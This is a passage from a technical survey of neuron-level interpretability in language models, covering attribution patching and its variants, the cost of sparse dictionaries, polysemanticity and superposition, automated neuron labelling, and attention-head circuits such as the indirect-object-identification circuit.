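A gradient describes only what happens near the current activation. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is steep around zero and almost flat far from it. If an intervention moves x from 6 to −6, the output drops from almost 1 to almost 0, a change of about −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies that slope by the change in x, −12, so it estimates a change of about −0.03 and misses about 97% of the effect.

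This is called saturation. Kramár and colleagues found it mainly in attention, where a similar function (a softmax) computes a head's weights from two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in a query or key has almost no effect, though a large one may shift the weight to another token. They fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

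The gradient estimate also fails when a neuron's effects along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries part of the cancelling effect, the rest shows up in the estimate. This takes roughly one extra backward pass per layer. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method greatly improved the ranking of the most underestimated neurons.

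They called the combined repairs AtP\* and recommended it for single prompt pairs. They recommended plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so a neuron that the method misses on one pair usually shows up on others.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the 2017 method behind the search for knowledge neurons, deals with saturation by measuring the slope at several points between the two activations. In the version Arora and colleagues describe, with h′ as the activation on the other prompt:

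score = (h − h′) · average of ∂m/∂h at points between h′ and h

In the sigmoid example, ten evenly spaced points from −4.8 to 6 give a score of 0.994, close to the true difference of 0.995. Two points, at 0 and 6, give 1.51, because the steepest part of the curve gets too much weight. One point, at 6, gives the same 0.03 as before. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which required ten backward passes. That still takes far less computation than patching every neuron.

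Researchers usually move many units at once so that each backward pass can score all of them. In a widely used variant called EAP-IG, they move the whole input in steps from one prompt to the other. The score then no longer estimates what happens when a single neuron changes.

This can be an advantage when neurons are redundant. Take a smooth version of the "A or B" gate, with output h1 + h2 − h1·h2 and both neurons at 1. The slope for h1 is 1 − h2, which is 0, so attribution patching gives h1 a score of 0. Ablation agrees, since removing h1 leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope as both neurons rise together from 0 to 1. That average is 0.5, so each neuron receives half the credit, and the method would identify two causes that exact single-neuron tests miss.

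### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the form of attribution patching but changed how they compute the gradient. (RelP is short for relevance patching.) They run the model as usual, then treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

- **Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its size. RelP holds the divisor constant.
- **Attention** takes a weighted sum over earlier tokens. RelP holds the weights constant.
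- **The MLP's nonlinearity** in many models multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. In SiLU, the version in the Llama models, the factor is σ(x). RelP holds the factor constant.
- **Gating** multiplies two activations together. RelP gives each of them half the credit. If the activations are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient would credit both with 6, although their product is only 6.

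Holding σ(x) constant helps where the ordinary gradient is misleading. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at about x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching estimates that setting x to 0 would have no effect. RelP multiplies −1.28 by σ(−1.28), about 0.22, and gets the correct contribution of −0.28.

RelP doesn't fix every case of saturation. If x moves from −6 to 6, SiLU's output rises by 6, but RelP predicts a rise of 0.03 and attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.15. This matters less when studying neurons in the strict sense, because a neuron's own nonlinearity comes before the point of intervention. The estimate still has to pass through the nonlinearities of neurons in later layers.

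Normalising the vector (3, 4) divides it by its length, 5, and we take the first coordinate of the result, 0.6, as the output. Multiplying each original coordinate by its gradient gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero even though the output is 0.6. RelP holds the divisor constant, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0. Setting each coordinate to zero in turn shows that the true contributions are 0.6 and −0.4. RelP is therefore exact for the first coordinate but leaves out the effect of the second, which changes the output only through the length. In a residual stream with thousands of coordinates, one neuron usually changes the length very little, so the error is smaller.

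Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

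Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores across each MLP output vector, so the figure of 0.006 describes how attribution patching performs on large units rather than on single neurons. Kramár and colleagues had expected the straight-line approximation to be worse for large units. For neurons, the main evidence for RelP comes from Arora and colleagues, who found that it produced better circuits than integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes.

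### What dictionaries cost

The usual alternatives to neurons require many additional weights. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that were eight times as wide as the vectors they encode. The model's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so each SAE has 32,768 features, with about 268 million weights in its encoder and decoder. One SAE per layer comes to 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself has. Arora and colleagues used SAEs at three places in each layer, which would bring the total to nearly 26 billion.

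A common rule of thumb is that running a network takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. By this estimate, training one such SAE per layer would take about as much compute per token as four forward passes, including running the model to produce activations. With a billion tokens of training text, the total would be roughly three times the compute needed to patch every neuron on 300 ten-token prompt pairs. This comparison is rough because the amount of training text varies and efficient software can save much of the work.

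The comparison also depends on how often someone uses the dictionary. A dictionary needs training only once, and other researchers can download it, whereas exhaustive patching starts again for every behaviour. But a new model needs new dictionaries. Arora and colleagues add that learned units make it difficult to follow a model through its training, because the dictionaries need additional computation as the model changes. Neurons are available at every stage without extra training.

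Once a dictionary exists, testing its features can take less compute than testing neurons, because most features are inactive on any given token and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite dictionaries in which only 10 to 20 features were active for a layer of 500 neurons, which reduces the number of units to test by a factor of 20 to 50. They caution that it was unclear whether dictionaries for much larger models could be as sparse and still reconstruct activations well.

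Someone also has to work out what the units respond to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They generated the descriptions with another 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the task, and reported that these were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. One SAE per layer at eight times the model's width would have more than a million features to describe, over twice the number of neurons. Labelling SAE features is therefore no less work than labelling neurons, though a description is only useful if it covers most of what the unit does.

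### What still needs an intervention

Attribution gives a list of candidates, and patching them shows which ones matter. Patching the top 1,024 neurons on 300 prompt pairs takes about 307,000 passes, the same as patching every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching removes false positives, but neurons that attribution wrongly ranked low are never tested. To account for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining units and calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, an upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

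Such checks are necessary because attribution methods often disagree. Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and RelP to search for circuits in five models on six tasks. At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. At that overlap, two circuits of 1,000 neurons each would share about 276. One of the methods may be wrong, or the network may contain several sets of neurons that can each support the behaviour, and we can't determine which from attribution scores alone.

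Ablation needs a control too, since removing any large set of neurons may harm a network. Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy fell when they ablated each circuit than when they ablated a random set of the same size and mix of unit types.

The same problem arises with single neurons. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) looked for a neuron that would make a fictional chat character more emotionally distant. They first tried four neurons from a public catalogue, and none worked. One, labelled "Partner", added words such as "partner" to the replies without changing the character's attitude.

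They then compared the model's activations on eight hand-written pairs, each with one guarded and one eager reply, and ranked the neurons by the difference. Their first attempts had produced neurons that did little or made the character sound like a help desk. After they rewrote the replies in the character's own voice, they found a neuron that worked. Three language models rated the character's distance on a five-point scale. Their average scores were 1.1 to 1.2 without intervention and 2.6 to 3.0 when the researchers increased the neuron's activation. Equally strong increases to three random neurons in the same layer gave averages between 1.2 and 2.0. Without this comparison, the researchers could have mistaken part of the change for an effect specific to the chosen neuron.

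This was a small study with an adaptive search, and the intervention had side effects. For example, the character sometimes refused to do maths when asked for 9 times 6. Still, the search took little effort, and most of the work went into checking whether the candidate did what its ranking suggested.

Intervening on every neuron has also become practical in some settings. A 2026 sweep covered all 442,368 MLP neurons of one language model. The experimenters pushed each neuron alone, once up and once down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. If the replies averaged 50 tokens, the sweep took about 44 million forward passes, fewer than are needed to patch every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on 300 prompt pairs. However, the sweep covered only one question. As with the sentiment neuron, pushing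 a neuron also doesn't by itself show that the model depends on it.

The compute needed to test every neuron is therefore a weak reason to avoid neurons when the aim is to find strong individual effects on a short, well-defined output. It remains a serious obstacle for long generated answers, where there may be no single word whose probability one can measure, and for groups of neurons that matter only together. Dictionary features share both difficulties. Researchers who train a dictionary must still search for combinations, and a wide dictionary contains more units to combine.

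## Polysemanticity and superposition, 2018 to 2023

Researchers moved away from single neurons partly because of the computation required, and partly because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers could measure such a neuron's effect precisely and still not know what the neuron did. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. People sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

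### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers noticed mixed responses before they had a theory to explain them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. Neuroscientists call a related phenomenon in the brain "mixed selectivity".

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the neuron was detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, the researchers looked at images optimised to activate it as strongly as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron responded to each of these separately.

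The introductory LessWrong post *What are polysemantic neurons* explains that if the neuron detected "sleekness", for example, the images should also have included other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. This test can rule out only shared properties that someone thinks of, and in 2026 other researchers reinterpreted the neuron.

Olah and colleagues called a neuron polysemantic only if it responded to unrelated things. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing either left or right, combining the outputs of earlier neurons that detect each direction separately. Olah and colleagues did not count these neurons as polysemantic, because the two kinds of image are related. The definition therefore depends on someone's judgement of what is related.

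Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace a network's computations. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 relationships. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues still believed that people could understand the typical one.

Language models looked less promising. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The neuron whose activity best matched Arabic script responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script made up only a small fraction of the text that activated it. It is hard to think of one concept that covers everything the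 first neuron responded to, though "not English" could perhaps count as one for the second.

### Superposition as an explanation

Olah and colleagues based their explanation on another part of InceptionV1, where a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, even though the network had already separated cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that sharing neurons in this way frees others for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

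A space with n dimensions can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with n. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in the 14,336-dimensional space of MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B typically have a cosine of about 0.008 in magnitude.

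A later layer can read the strength of a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction. If directions overlap, an active concept makes others appear slightly active too, an effect called interference. With random directions in the Llama layer, one concept with a strength of 1 would change the reading of another by about 0.008. If 1,000 such concepts were active at once, their errors would add up to about 0.26. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

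### The toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to show that training could produce such an arrangement. They used tiny networks and artificial data, so they knew exactly which concepts were present. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per concept. A number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a vector h with only m coordinates, then tries to reconstruct it:

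h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Column i of W is the direction of concept i. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, gives the dot product of h with each concept's direction, and b is a list of constants that training can adjust. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ I_i · (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of concept i. Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important concepts, giving them perpendicular directions, and dropping the rest. Any overlap would cause errors that cost more than the extra concepts are worth.

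The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. Suppose two concepts share one dimension, with W = (1, −1). If only the first is active, with a strength of 1, then h = 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. It is also perfect if only the second is active. If both have a strength of 1, they cancel, and the network reconstructs neither.

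The alternative is to give the dimension to one concept and always guess the average value of the other. If the two concepts are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 with a dedicated dimension and p²/3 with opposite directions (with b = 0).

| Probability that each concept is active | Loss, one concept has the dimension | Loss, opposite directions |
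|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The advantage is large for rare concepts because the two almost never occur together.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendency in larger examples, including a network trained to store five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

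In networks with one dimension for two concepts, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second concept. The network ignored the second concept, used the whole dimension for it, or stored both in opposite directions, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. Tom McGrath of DeepMind repeated the experiments and found a fourth outcome when both concepts were common and important, in which the network gave them nearly the same direction and so could not distinguish them.

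When all concepts are equally important and equally sparse, their directions tend to form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues calculated the share of a dimension that each concept gets:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the direction of concept i, Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes concept i itself. A concept in a pair of opposites gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. Three concepts in a plane form an equilateral triangle, and each gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension. In a network with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered around fractions like these. Elhage and colleagues doubted that real networks would have such neat geometry.

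Which concepts occur together also affects how a network arranges them. The toy networks usually assigned perpendicular directions to concepts that tended to appear together and opposite directions to those that never did. Bricken and colleagues similarly explained their mixed-language neuron by noting that a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so languages can share a neuron with little interference.

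*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model, with equally important concepts, to divide superposition into stages. It distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but the network still drops some concepts, from full representation, in which the network keeps them all.

### When the toy model has neurons

The hidden vector h in this model has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are more like those of the residual stream than like neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They trained the network to compute the absolute value of each input, which needs a nonlinearity. Without superposition, computing it takes two neurons per concept, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave the network 100 concepts, some far more important than others, but only 40 neurons.

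| Probability that a concept is active | What the neurons were like |
|---|---|
| 1 or 0.3 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, representing less important concepts |
| 0.01 or 0.003 | More of them polysemantic, and increasingly mixed |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

A single layer could therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic ones tended to represent the most important concepts. Many neurons represented one main concept with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main concept, while its weaker ones come from a mixture, so someone who looked only at the strongest activations could mistake it for a monosemantic neuron.

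These experiments show that superposition can occur and when it is useful, but they don't show how much of it there is in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where concepts are more specific and probably rarer. This is consistent with the toy models, but concepts in later layers may also be harder for people to recognise, which would make more neurons look polysemantic.

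### What overlapping concepts do to an intervention

Two small examples show why the arrangement of concepts matters for causal analysis. In both, we measure a concept's strength as the dot product of the activations with the unit vector for that concept's direction.

In the first example, two neurons represent two concepts. Concept A lies along (1, 1)/√2 and concept B along (1, −1)/√2. When A is active at strength 1 and B is absent, both neurons have an activation of about 0.71. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 0.71). The reading of A drops to 0.5, and the reading of B becomes −0.5, although B is still absent from the input. If the output changes, we can't tell how much of the change comes from losing half of A and how much from the false reading of B.

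This example involves no superposition, because there are two concepts and two dimensions. Removing the component along (1, 1)/√2 takes away A completely and leaves B at zero. The difficulty comes from intervening along the neurons' axes when the concepts lie along other axes. (A ReLU neuron couldn't take the negative value that B requires here, but a residual-stream coordinate or a gated neuron in a Llama model could.)

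In the second example, three concepts share two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose only B is active, with a strength of 1. The readings of A and C are both −0.5, which a ReLU would turn into zero. To check whether A matters, we remove its direction by setting the first coordinate to zero. A is inactive, so ideally this would change nothing, but it reduces the reading of B from 1 to 0.75. Rotating the axes doesn't solve the problem, because two perpendicular axes cannot line up with three directions.

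In both examples, removing a direction that has a cosine of c with an active concept's direction reduces that concept's reading from 1 to 1 − c². The cosine is about 0.71 in the first example and −0.5 in the second. For two random directions in the Llama layer it is about 0.008, so removing one would reduce the reading of the other by less than 0.01%. Superposition in a wide layer therefore does not necessarily prevent interventions on one concept at a time. Finding the concept's direction is the harder problem, and related concepts may overlap far more than random directions do.

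We could also estimate which concepts are active before removing anything. In the second example, the reading of A is negative, so we would treat A as absent and leave the activations unchanged. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea with a large dictionary of learned directions.

### Other reasons a neuron can look polysemantic

The rotated concepts in the first example are one alternative to superposition. They can arise from the computation itself. A network can multiply x and y by using the identity

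xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

Neurons that compute the first square respond when either x or y is large, so they may look polysemantic to someone who varies one input at a time. The network handles only two quantities, and a rotation would separate them. We could also treat x + y as a single concept, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues studied simple networks with at least as many neurons as concepts, so each concept could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several concepts. Noise during training, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, could then preserve this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

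A neuron may look polysemantic because the researcher doesn't recognise the single concept it responds to. Someone who had never heard of the nightshade family would think this of a neuron that responds to tomatoes, tobacco and petunias. Olah and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. They were confused at first, but later concluded that these neurons help detect the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

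The way researchers count concepts can also mislead them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that texts about different concepts may contain the same word. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would be active in texts about rivers and in texts about finance. Researchers who count topics would classify it as polysemantic, though it may only be detecting a word.

These explanations make different predictions about how many concepts a layer can represent. If there are no more concepts than neurons, the concepts' directions can all be perpendicular, and a rotation can recover them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore sets a stricter standard for superposition, under which a researcher should show that the concepts' directions overlap and that a stated method can recover the concepts from the activations. Recovering more concepts than there are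 neurons would show that the layer represents more concepts than perpendicular directions allow. The cat-and-car neuron does not meet this standard because it is a single neuron with three apparent meanings. The car concept spread over dog neurons shows that the network puts different concepts in the same neurons, but not that it has more concepts than neurons.

### Sparse probing in language models

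Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for both kinds of neuron in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons from a layer. A single neuron may represent a concept if a probe with k = 1 detects it well, while the concept may be spread across several neurons if the probe needs more than one. They tested more than 100 concepts, including grammatical categories, programming languages and facts about people.

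Gurnee and colleagues found their clearest evidence for superposition in 21 compound words, such as "social security". A model receives each compound as two tokens and has to combine them into a new meaning. The researchers searched for neurons that responded to a compound but not to either word in other pairs. For each compound, they found many neurons that separated these cases almost perfectly. In a much larger collection of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

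Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each respond to "social security" and to a thousand other phrases, but no other phrase activates all three. The sum of their activations is then highest for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated this phrase almost perfectly from the other token combinations they observed. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so they can't interfere with one another.

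Gurnee and colleagues described this as the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. It shows that polysemantic neurons can jointly represent something specific. But 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer, so the result doesn't directly show that there were more concepts than neurons. That claim depends on how many common phrases a model probably has to recognise. The researchers also found that neurons in early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which they expected if those layers used superposition.

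Other neurons looked monosemantic. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded almost exclusively to French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. One responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. They tested several of these neurons by fixing each at zero. The model's predictions became worse on the kind of text the neuron responded to and hardly changed on other text.

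The effect was smaller in larger models. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, increased the loss on French text by 8%. Removing a French neuron from the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, increased it by only 0.2%. Finlayson and colleagues had seen the same trend.

Gurnee and colleagues warned that it is extremely difficult to prove a neuron monosemantic. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, which could belong to the same concept or to a second one. A neuron may also respond to something so rare that a sample of text doesn't include it. Another neuron they studied identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (1 is perfect), but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to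 affect the score.

If a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, that doesn't prove superposition either. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe that reads only one of these neurons would perform poorly and a probe that reads all three would perform well, even though each neuron is monosemantic.

### Automated labels and their causal effects

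Sparse probing starts with a concept and looks for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started with the neurons instead, using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

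OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, about 1.7%. Polysemanticity is only one possible cause of a low score. The explanation may also be wrong or too short to cover a complicated concept, or GPT-4 may predict activations badly from a good explanation. Many readers nonetheless took the low scores as evidence that most neurons are polysemantic.

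OpenAI's summary of the work gives some reason to suspect GPT-4's explanations. They were worse than those written by people, and scores improved when GPT-4 revised them after thinking of counterexamples. In 2026, other researchers disputed that the GPT-2 XL results were evidence about the neurons themselves.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the labels of the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained. In what they called the observational mode, they checked whether each neuron responded to the texts its label described. The neurons activated on 64% of the texts that should have activated them (a precision of 0.64), and the labels covered only half of the texts that did activate them (a recall of 0.50).

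In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron was a causal mediator of the concept in its label. For example, if a neuron is labeled as responding to years, replacing its activation with the value from a text about another year should change what the model does with the year. They found no evidence that the neurons mediated the concepts in their labels, and reported in their published summary that even the most confident explanations had little or no causal efficacy.

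This was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use labels to choose which neurons to intervene on. Chawla and Dhiman later had a similar problem with their "Partner" neuron. A neuron with a wrong label may still mediate some other concept, so neither result shows that neurons have no effects.

### Training models with cleaner neurons

If training produces polysemantic neurons, a different training method or architecture might prevent them. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues replaced the nonlinearity in the MLP with a function they called SoLU:

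SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, giving the largest share to the largest coordinate. If four neurons receive the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU outputs about 3.8 for the first and 0 for the others. If the inputs are (4, 4, 4, 4), it outputs 1 for each. A concept that activates one neuron strongly therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread over several neurons becomes weaker.

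Raters who did not know which model a neuron came from found more neurons interpretable in the SoLU models. But these models needed an extra layer normalisation after SoLU to perform as well as ordinary ones. This normalisation rescales the activations, so it can restore a weak signal spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some concepts had become harder to find as others became easier. Bills and colleagues later found that changing the activation function could also improve the scores of automated explanations.

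Bricken and colleagues took the idea further by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removes superposition, because the network can no longer represent a concept as a combination of neurons. The neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. To explain why, Bricken and colleagues imagined a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has a different correct next word.

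If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions as measured by cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, which is higher when the model gives the correct word less probability.

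Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes would not produce fully monosemantic language models. They instead left the trained network unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in its activations. They trained the autoencoder to minimise squared error, which does not favour combining concepts in one unit the way cross-entropy does.

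## Attention heads, subspaces and directions, 2021 to 2025

Sparse autoencoders were one response to polysemantic neurons. Many researchers instead studied larger parts of the network, such as layers and attention heads, which are few enough to test one by one. Others used labelled examples, or a hypothesis about how the network performs a task, to find the directions or subspaces that represent a particular concept.

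### Layers

To test a layer, a researcher replaces its whole output at one token position with the output from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, did this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model usually continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

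The other prompt was the same text with "Mary and John" changed to "John and Mary", so the right answer was still "Mary". When Makelov and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token after layer 8 (counting from 0), the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 54.8% of cases. By that layer, the last position therefore holds information about the order of the names, and later layers use it.

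Mueller and colleagues recommend layers mainly as a starting point for finer investigation, because such a coarse result doesn't show how the layer represents the order.

### A circuit of attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the same behaviour with attention heads. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit (a score that the model converts into a probability) than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The difference between the two logits averaged 3.56.

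They used a method called path patching, which changes a head's effect along chosen routes only. For example, they could change what a head contributes directly to the output while blocking its influence on other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names. They began with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back through the network. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

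1. At the second "John", some heads give most of their attention to the first "John" or to the word after it. They record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
2. At the last word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect this information and add it to the residual stream. It changes the queries of later heads so that they give less attention to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads copy the name that still has their attention, which is "Mary".

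The name movers gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. In a separate test of copying, all three ranked the name they were given among the top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

If this explanation is right, the model should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

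Heads suit this task because they move information between positions, which a neuron in an MLP block cannot do. But the circuit excludes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left intact in their main experiments. Ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The heads therefore depend on neurons whose role the circuit doesn't describe.

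### Heads that compensate and heads with several jobs

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others had more varied roles. One seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspected that the model could compensate for lost heads because it had been trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

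The full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, retained 87% of the model's preference. Wang and colleagues also applied a stricter test of completeness than the one defined earlier, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the preferences that remained. The two differed little when the heads were chosen at random, but a greedy search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original preference of 3.56. The circuit describes the intact model well, but it does not account for everything the model can do when some heads are missing.

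A head can also have different functions in different contexts. Some of the heads that detected the repeated "John" were induction heads, which researchers already knew from another task. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. In this circuit, the same heads supply the position of a name instead.

Mueller and colleagues describe attention heads as almost always polysemantic, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that individual heads are no easier to interpret than individual neurons. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers before the network adds its output to the residual stream, compared with one for a neuron, so a head has room for many concepts. Studying heads therefore shortens the search but doesn't remove the polysemanticity that led researchers away from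 neurons.

### Distributed alignment search

A subspace can be smaller than a head and can combine coordinates from many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such subspaces. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then searches for the parts of the network that implement it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

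One of their tasks was to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. Given w, x, y and z, the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if neither holds. DAS works as follows:

1. Write an algorithm with intermediate variables. Here V1 records whether w = x, V2 records whether y = z, and the answer is "true" if V1 = V2.
2. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would answer if V1 came from the source and everything else came from the base.
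3. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions k. Start with a matrix R whose k rows are perpendicular and have length 1.
4. Run the network on both inputs and replace the base activation h with h + RᵀR(h_source − h).
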